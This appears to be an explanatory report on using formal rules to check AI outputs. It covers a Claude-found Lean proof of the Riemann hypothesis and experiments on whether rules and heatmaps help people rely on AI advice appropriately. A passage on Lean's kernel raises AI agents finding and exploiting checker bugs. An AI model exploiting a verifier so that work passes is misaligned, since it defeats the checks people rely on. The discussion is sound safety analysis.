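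The same division of labour has produced much stronger results in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's language model, Claude. The proof is written in the language of the proof checker Lean and has 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read.

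The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
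- Several independently written checkers accepted every step.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own check of all 175,187 files and found no errors. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein is also writing an account that people can follow, but his 265-page draft still leaves thirteen steps to be proved in conventional form. The certainty of the proof doesn't depend on that account. Langley (2026) explains in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, in theory only the proof's existence matters, not its contents.

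People still have to check the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily it can be wrong. An obvious way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is to say that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake can also make a statement too easy to prove, which is worse because the checker will then accept a proof of the wrong theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI published 290 mathematical results with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

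The checker can also have bugs. Lean's kernel, the small component that must accept every proof, needed several repairs in 2026 after AI agents became good at finding vulnerabilities in software. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes an additional checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both under close human supervision. Breitner, who supervised the work, had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

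### Why theorems are easier to check than refunds

Specialists had to translate the Riemann hypothesis into Lean only once, and they finished before anyone had a proof, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Each of a chatbot's answers needs a new translation, which a language model produces within seconds and nobody checks. An and colleagues also point out that research on translating mathematics usually starts from a theory that people have already formalized, whereas their system has to formalize the policy too.

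Mathematical terms have exact definitions, but companies often choose words like "may be entitled" to leave room for judgement. A mathematical statement also doesn't depend on facts that a user reports, while a refund can depend on whether a doctor's note is genuine. Rejection is a minor problem in mathematics because the model can try again. Retrying is less practical when a customer is waiting, since the three translations alone take 5 to 15 seconds on average.

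Business policies are usually harder to formalize than theorems, but the difference is one of degree. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, in Lean took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, and any of them could contain a mistake. Some business policies, meanwhile, are nearly as exact as theorems. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates the company's answer-checking service on mortgage approvals, where the rules set limits for the down payment and the credit score.

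### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would expect hand-built rules to lose in the long run. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and general methods that use more computation overtake these systems. In 1997, a computer using massive search beat the world chess champion, while most computer-chess researchers had been pursuing methods based on human understanding of the game. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern, with learning playing a growing part.

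For company policies, the argument is that time spent revising Ryanair's rules is wasted, because a better model will soon read the policy correctly by itself. The tests by An and colleagues give this some support. Letting the single judge reason for longer, without any rules, raised its recall from 35.4% to 55.0% and slightly improved its precision. Giving the three-vote judge the extracted rules did not clearly improve it. Reading the rules instead of the document made it stricter, with recall falling from 29.0% to 24.7% and soundness rising from 98.3% to 98.9%. Reading both made it more lenient, with recall rising to 34.2% and soundness falling to 97.6%.

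The 2026 evidence on reasoning puzzles also supports Sutton's view. Leading language models now score far higher on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 test than AlexNot, a system without neural networks that searches for short programs to solve them. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports that AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. The best contest entries of 2025 solved a similar share of the private ones. Combining AlexNot with a neural system gave 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. AlexNot's advantages are that it is cheap and people can read its reasoning.

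Rules can still make weaker models more capable. *NeSy-RAG* (2026) has a language model turn documents into logic programs, then answers questions by running them. It was more accurate than the usual method, in which the model searches for relevant passages and reads them, and took 7.4 seconds per question instead of 11.4. The models were small, so this may be the kind of short-term gain that Sutton describes. The model wrote the rules itself, though, so the system depends less on hand-built knowledge.

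Sutton's argument is much weaker against rules that check results. All his examples concern how a program finds a good move or recognizes speech or images. When Go programs learned by playing against themselves, the exact rules of Go still determined who had won, and learning worked because they did so reliably. Lean does the same for proofs. It didn't limit how Claude looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it made the proof trustworthy even though nobody had read it. Better models have also strengthened the checker, since Claude wrote con-leche. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and says he wants agents that learn from their own experience.

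A company also decides its own policy, so more data can't improve it as it could improve a theory. Employees have to wait a year for parental leave because the company decided so. A model trained on past decisions could learn clerks' mistakes, as with Allianz's bills, so somebody has to state the rule, whatever model applies it.

Sutton's objection does apply to the translation between ordinary language and logic, which learned models already do in Amazon's system. An and colleagues expect this translation to improve as language models do. But the chatbots will improve too, and if they eventually misapply a policy less often than the translation models mistranslate an answer, the check will mainly delay correct answers. A company can detect this by having people review a sample of the rejected answers and count how many were wrong.

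## Whether rules help people rely on a system correctly

When Amazon's checker rejects a chatbot's answer, it returns the rule it applied, and a reviewer may have to decide whether the checker or the chatbot is right. Loan officers, mechanics and insurance clerks face similar decisions, and developers usually assume that a readable rule helps. For example, in *SupRB*, Heider, Pätzel and Hähner (2020) describe a program that learns IF-THEN rules for setting up industrial machines. They argue that operators won't accept recommendations they don't trust, and expect readable rules to increase that trust. But they tested the program on mathematical functions and a simplified model of 3D printing, not with operators.

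Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, cite a survey of 62 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 97% stressed that explanations serve a need of users, but 41% did not test their explanations on users. Barbado and Corcho also warn that explanations can score well on computed measures, such as precision, and still not help anyone.

### Understanding, trust and appropriate reliance

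Understanding a system means being able to predict what it will do in a new situation and explain why. Trust is the willingness to accept its outputs. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A mechanic can understand an alarm rule and still distrust it, or trust it without understanding it, but only appropriate reliance consistently leads to good decisions.

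Suppose a system advises an engineer 100 times to stop a pump or keep it running, and 80 of these recommendations are right. The engineer makes the final decision, either alone with the recommendation or with one of two invented kinds of rule beside it:

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 60 | 8 | 68 | 72 |
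| Rules that reassure | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Rules that expose errors | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |

With the reassuring rules, the engineer follows the system more often and would probably report more trust, but makes four more mistakes. With the rules that expose errors, the engineer follows just as much advice and makes 24 more right decisions. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a trust questionnaire or a count of how often people follow the system, so they have to count separately how often people follow right and wrong advice.

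For decisions with two options, the result depends on three numbers:

share of right decisions = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Here a is the system's accuracy, and r and w are the shares of right and wrong advice that people follow. For the reassuring rules, this gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If an explanation raises r and w by the same amount, decisions improve whenever the system is right more than half the time. Better decisions therefore don't prove that people have become better at spotting errors.

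Researchers can also ask people to decide before they see the advice and then let them revise their decision, as Burkart and colleagues did in an experiment with four kinds of support. This separates people who changed their decision to follow the advice from those who would have agreed with it anyway.

### Tables, trees and lists

Credit-scoring researchers had recommended decision tables to loan officers because every applicant falls into exactly one row. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and his colleagues later had inexperienced users solve problems with tables, decision trees, ordinary IF-THEN rules and oblique rules, whose conditions use weighted sums of the inputs, as Bern2Edge's do. Participants were most accurate, fastest and most confident in their answers when using tables, and they also voted tables the easiest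 to use.

Other experiments favour other formats. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes one in which people simulating investment strategies did better with trees than with a hierarchical table. In another, structured text beat both trees and tables when people had to pick out specific conditions. Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people interpret separate IF-THEN rules faster and more accurately than a list joined by ELSE, such as Rudin's rules for predicting arrests. This is probably because a rule late in such a list applies only if none of the earlier ones do, so the reader has to keep those in mind. The best format therefore seems to depend on whether someone wants to look up one applicant or find out when applicants get refused.

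It also depends on the reader. *How Simple Can It Get* (2026) showed finance and risk staff and AI researchers four ways of writing the same model, for a loan data set and a fraud data set. One was a formula that multiplies inputs together, and the others were simplified rules. In all four forms, people correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of cases. Their preferences differed much more:

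| Preferred form | Finance and risk staff | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Point-based rules | 29% | 72% |
| Formula | 14% | 10% |

A developer who picks the format that colleagues like may pick the wrong one for the risk department. Participants didn't see how accurately each format predicted, so we can't tell from their choices how much accuracy they would give up for a more convenient rule.

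### Trees that use familiar concepts

Confalonieri, Weyde and Besold (2021) tested whether people understand a decision tree better if its questions use general concepts from the field. They compared Trepan, which builds one from a neural network's answers, with a version that also uses an ontology, a formal description of a field's concepts and how they are related. This version favours questions about general concepts over very specific ones.

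The 63 volunteers were students and the researchers' friends and acquaintances. Of these, 34 worked with trees about loans and 29 with trees about heart disease. They had three main tasks:

- Classify a case, such as whether the bank will lend to a man with two children and an income above 50,000 euros.
- Judge a statement, such as whether a woman's level of education can affect the decision.
- Find a change, such as what a man with three children could do to become eligible after the bank has refused him.

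| Task | Correct: Trepan | Correct: with ontology | Time: Trepan | Time: with ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find a change | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

The ontology helped in every task and reduced fidelity only slightly, from 92.7% to 92.6% for loans and from 89.2% to 88.2% for heart disease. Accuracy fell more, by 1.6 points for loans and 3.2 points for heart disease.

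The experiment also tests the common practice of measuring comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions. People did worse with larger trees, so size matters. But they also understood one of the two kinds of tree, built with or without the ontology, clearly better, while a formula for complexity gave both almost the same score (3.46 with the ontology and 3.56 without, for heart disease), so counting would have missed most of this difference.

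The third task matters most to a refused applicant, or to a fleet manager who wants to save fuel. Even with the better trees, a third of the answers were wrong, even though 28 of the 63 participants had a PhD. A company probably can't expect customers to work out from a tree what to change, so the program should state the change.

### Advice that is sometimes wrong

The participants in these experiments only had to read the rules. Van der Waa and colleagues also tested what people do when a system gives them bad advice. Their participants were healthy people who imagined having type 1 diabetes, which requires choosing a dose of insulin before a meal. A fictitious system advised them to take more or less than usual. Each situation listed three factors, such as hours of sleep, the temperature and planned exercise.

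One group saw rules giving the threshold at which the advice would change. A second saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved right and one in which different advice had proved right. A third got no explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the rules had no errors from imperfect extraction.

The first experiment tested understanding in 45 people, divided into the three groups. After 18 practice situations, they had to predict the system's advice in 30 new ones and name the decisive factor. People who had seen rules were clearly better at naming the factor than either other group. But they were not clearly better at predicting the advice, even though the rules had included the thresholds. Several participants said it was hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held.

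People who had seen rules also felt that they understood the system better than those without an explanation. This feeling was almost unrelated to their performance. Its correlation was −0.007 with predicting the advice and 0.19 with naming the factor. This is a reason for caution about surveys of preferences, such as Feng's at Siemens.

In the second experiment, with 45 other people, a third of the advice was wrong because some of the system's thresholds were wrong. For example, the correct dose was higher than usual at temperatures above 26 °C, but the system accounted for heat only above 31 °C. Attentive participants could have spotted this, because the rule gave the system's threshold and, during the 18 practice rounds, they learned after each decision whether it had been right.

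Participants who saw explanations followed the advice more often than those who saw none. The evidence is strong for explanations that showed past situations (p < 0.001) and weak for those that showed rules (p = 0.049). The result for rules also depends on excluding one participant who had followed only a third of the advice. The number of right decisions did not clearly differ between groups, but with about 15 people in each, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The results are a reason to worry about systems like the one for Allianz's dental bills, which can attach a rule to a wrong answer. The insurer valued having an understandable reason for every answer, but a clerk may accept a wrong answer more readily because it comes with a reason.

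Participants also misjudged the system's accuracy. In the first experiment it was always right, though nobody told them so, and they estimated its accuracy at 75% on average. In the second it was right 67% of the time, and they again estimated 75%, despite the feedback.

### Transparent models and large mistakes

The test of hand-written rules involved only 45 people, but a much larger study also found that transparency doesn't automatically help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes a series of randomized experiments in which 3,800 participants made predictions with the help of a model. The model's outputs were the same for everyone, but the experiments varied the number of inputs and whether participants could see how the model worked.

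Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. People who could see the model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that these people had too much information to take in.

These experiments complicate the argument that a company should use an interpretable model because people can catch its errors. In Rudin's New York power grid example, engineers found errors by studying a model at length, whereas the participants in these experiments had to judge one prediction after another. A model can help its developers and still distract the operator. Van der Waa and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which explanations with too many factors made people rely too much on the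 system, while those with too few made them rely too much on themselves. Showing an operator every condition of a long rule could therefore do harm, and it may be safer to leave out the conditions that everybody takes for granted.

### Heatmaps at a Siemens factory

The best evidence from a factory concerns pictures rather than rules. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked a whole shift of 48 Siemens workers to inspect photographs of electronic products for defects, such as missing components. Each worker judged 200 photographs in at most 35 minutes. The task copied one that Siemens workers do in their jobs.

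All workers saw a picture of a faultless product and a score from the AI between 0 (certainly defective) and 100 (certainly faultless). Only a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, which colours the area where the AI suspects a defect. A second experiment used the same design with 113 American radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 X-ray images.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective products that people recognize as defective and the share of faultless products they recognize as faultless. Someone who approves every product scores 50%.

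| | Workers: score only | Workers: with heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

The factory workers followed more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones, which are the two parts of appropriate reliance. They needed no more time, about five seconds per photograph, and the share of defects they found rose from 82% to 93%.

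Workers without heatmaps did seven points worse than the AI would have alone, because they overruled it too often when it was right. With heatmaps, they did slightly better than the AI. If the AI was right about 95% of the time, then by the formula above, roughly nine tenths of the gain in right decisions came from workers accepting correct predictions and one tenth from catching more errors.

The radiologists also made better decisions with heatmaps. The share of right predictions they followed rose by 9.7 points, but the share of wrong ones they followed also rose, by 6.9 points, which is closer to persuasion than to appropriate reliance. By the formula, this change improves decisions overall as long as the AI is right more than about 42% of the time. The gain came from fewer false alarms, since both groups found 90.4% of the lesions.

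These percentages don't apply to rules, because nobody in the experiments read one. But the reason the heatmaps worked in the factory may apply. A heatmap shows the worker where to look, and the worker can compare that spot with the picture of the faultless product. The Porto rule about pressure at the escape valve could work the same way, because it identifies the valve a mechanic should inspect. The insulin rules gave participants a threshold they could check only through feedback. A 110-condition rule for a Telefónica vehicle would not show anyone where to look.

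The radiologists could also examine the marked area, though, and they still accepted more wrong predictions. A shadow on an X-ray is often ambiguous, whereas a component is usually either there or missing. Rules are therefore most likely to help when a person can check the answer at a glance, and less likely to help in borderline cases, where advice matters most.

### Specialists who find errors in the data

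People can also study a model's rules before it goes into service. *RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this, which displays the rules of models made of many decision trees. Every path through a tree is already a rule, so the rules don't have to be extracted as they would from a neural network, but there are far too many to read. The tool selects 80 rules, including unusual ones, that together reproduce the model's outputs as closely as possible. Each row of the display is a rule and each column is an input. The user can pick a rule to see similar ones or the cases it covers.

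A bank account manager with two years of experience tried the tool, together with a data scientist, on a public data set of 690 credit-card applications. The model, a random forest, had 7,085 rules and was 83.6% accurate. For this kind of model, the 80 selected rules matched its output on about 95% of test cases. The two experts worked through the rules in three steps:

1. The manager noticed a common rule with unusually low confidence. Some of the applicants it covered had no job, no income and earlier defaults, but their applications were labelled "approved". Most other applicants with the same problems had been rejected. He changed the inconsistent labels to "rejected", and after retraining, the model was 86.2% accurate.
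2. He then looked at the rule that differed most from the others. It approved young, single, unemployed applicants and covered only one person, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience. He changed this label too.
3. Among the 20 most unusual rules, the pair attributed two to wrong labels and 16 to coincidences in the data. One of these rules seemed to approve people partly for having a driving licence, when the real reason was probably their income and clean record. The experts corrected the labels and added new training cases to break up the coincidences, and accuracy rose to 88.6%.

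This is an example of what Nössig and colleagues had hoped for at Allianz, where rules were supposed to reveal clerks' inconsistent decisions. The gain in accuracy is less certain than it looks. On the 500 test cases, the first correction added 13 right answers and the later ones added 12. Only about 170 of those cases were real; the data scientist generated the rest with a program, and the same two experts labelled them. The improvement therefore partly measures how well the model agrees with the person who had just corrected its training data. The labels also record whether the bank approved an application, not whether the customer repaid, so nobody knows whether the corrected model would lead to better lending decisions.

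A stock trader used the tool on a larger model, with 81,000 rules, that predicted whether share prices would rise, fall or stay stable. One rule predicted a rise for certain bank shares that otherwise looked stable. Banks had been growing when the training data were collected, but the pattern had since disappeared. He removed industry from the model's inputs, and accuracy on bank shares rose from 48.9% to 51.2%. After further changes, overall accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.2%. He appears to have checked each change against the same test period, which tends to make such gains look larger than they are.

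The experts who tried the tool said it increased their trust in the models, but there was no comparison group, and some of them had helped design it. During the design, one expert explained that once he understood the common rules, he could trust the predictions without examining every application himself. This is risky because, in the credit-card example, the common rules mostly looked sensible, while 18 of the 20 most unusual ones had something wrong with them. Someone who read only the common rules and then stopped checking individual applications would miss those cases.

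### What remains unmeasured in plants

Studies have shown that well-chosen rules, trees and tables make it easier for lay readers to follow a model's logic and name the factor that decided a case. In a few detailed examples, rules have helped specialists with time to study a model find bad labels and coincidences. The evidence is weakest for the use industrial companies most often have in mind, which is showing a rule beside an alarm to help an operator decide whether to believe it. In the closest test, the insulin experiment, participants complied more but did not make clearly better decisions.

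In the industrial cases, neither the staff's review in Porto nor Feng's survey shows whether a rule would have stopped someone from acting on a false alarm. The laboratory experiments don't show what happens after months of use, when operators may have stopped reading the rules or learned which ones to ignore.

A plant could measure whether rules help people overrule wrong predictions, but it would need many wrong predictions to do so. Suppose rules raised the share that people overrule as much as heatmaps did at Siemens, from 86% to 97%. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would require roughly 105 wrong predictions in each group, with and without rules, assuming the decisions are independent. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, that means about 2,100 predictions per group. A smaller effect would require many more.

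Metro do Porto has too few failures to collect enough cases by waiting for new ones. It could replay old recordings to its mechanics, mix in false alarms, and show the rules to a randomly chosen half of the mechanics. It could then compare how many false alarms each group rejected, how many real faults each found, and how long each took.
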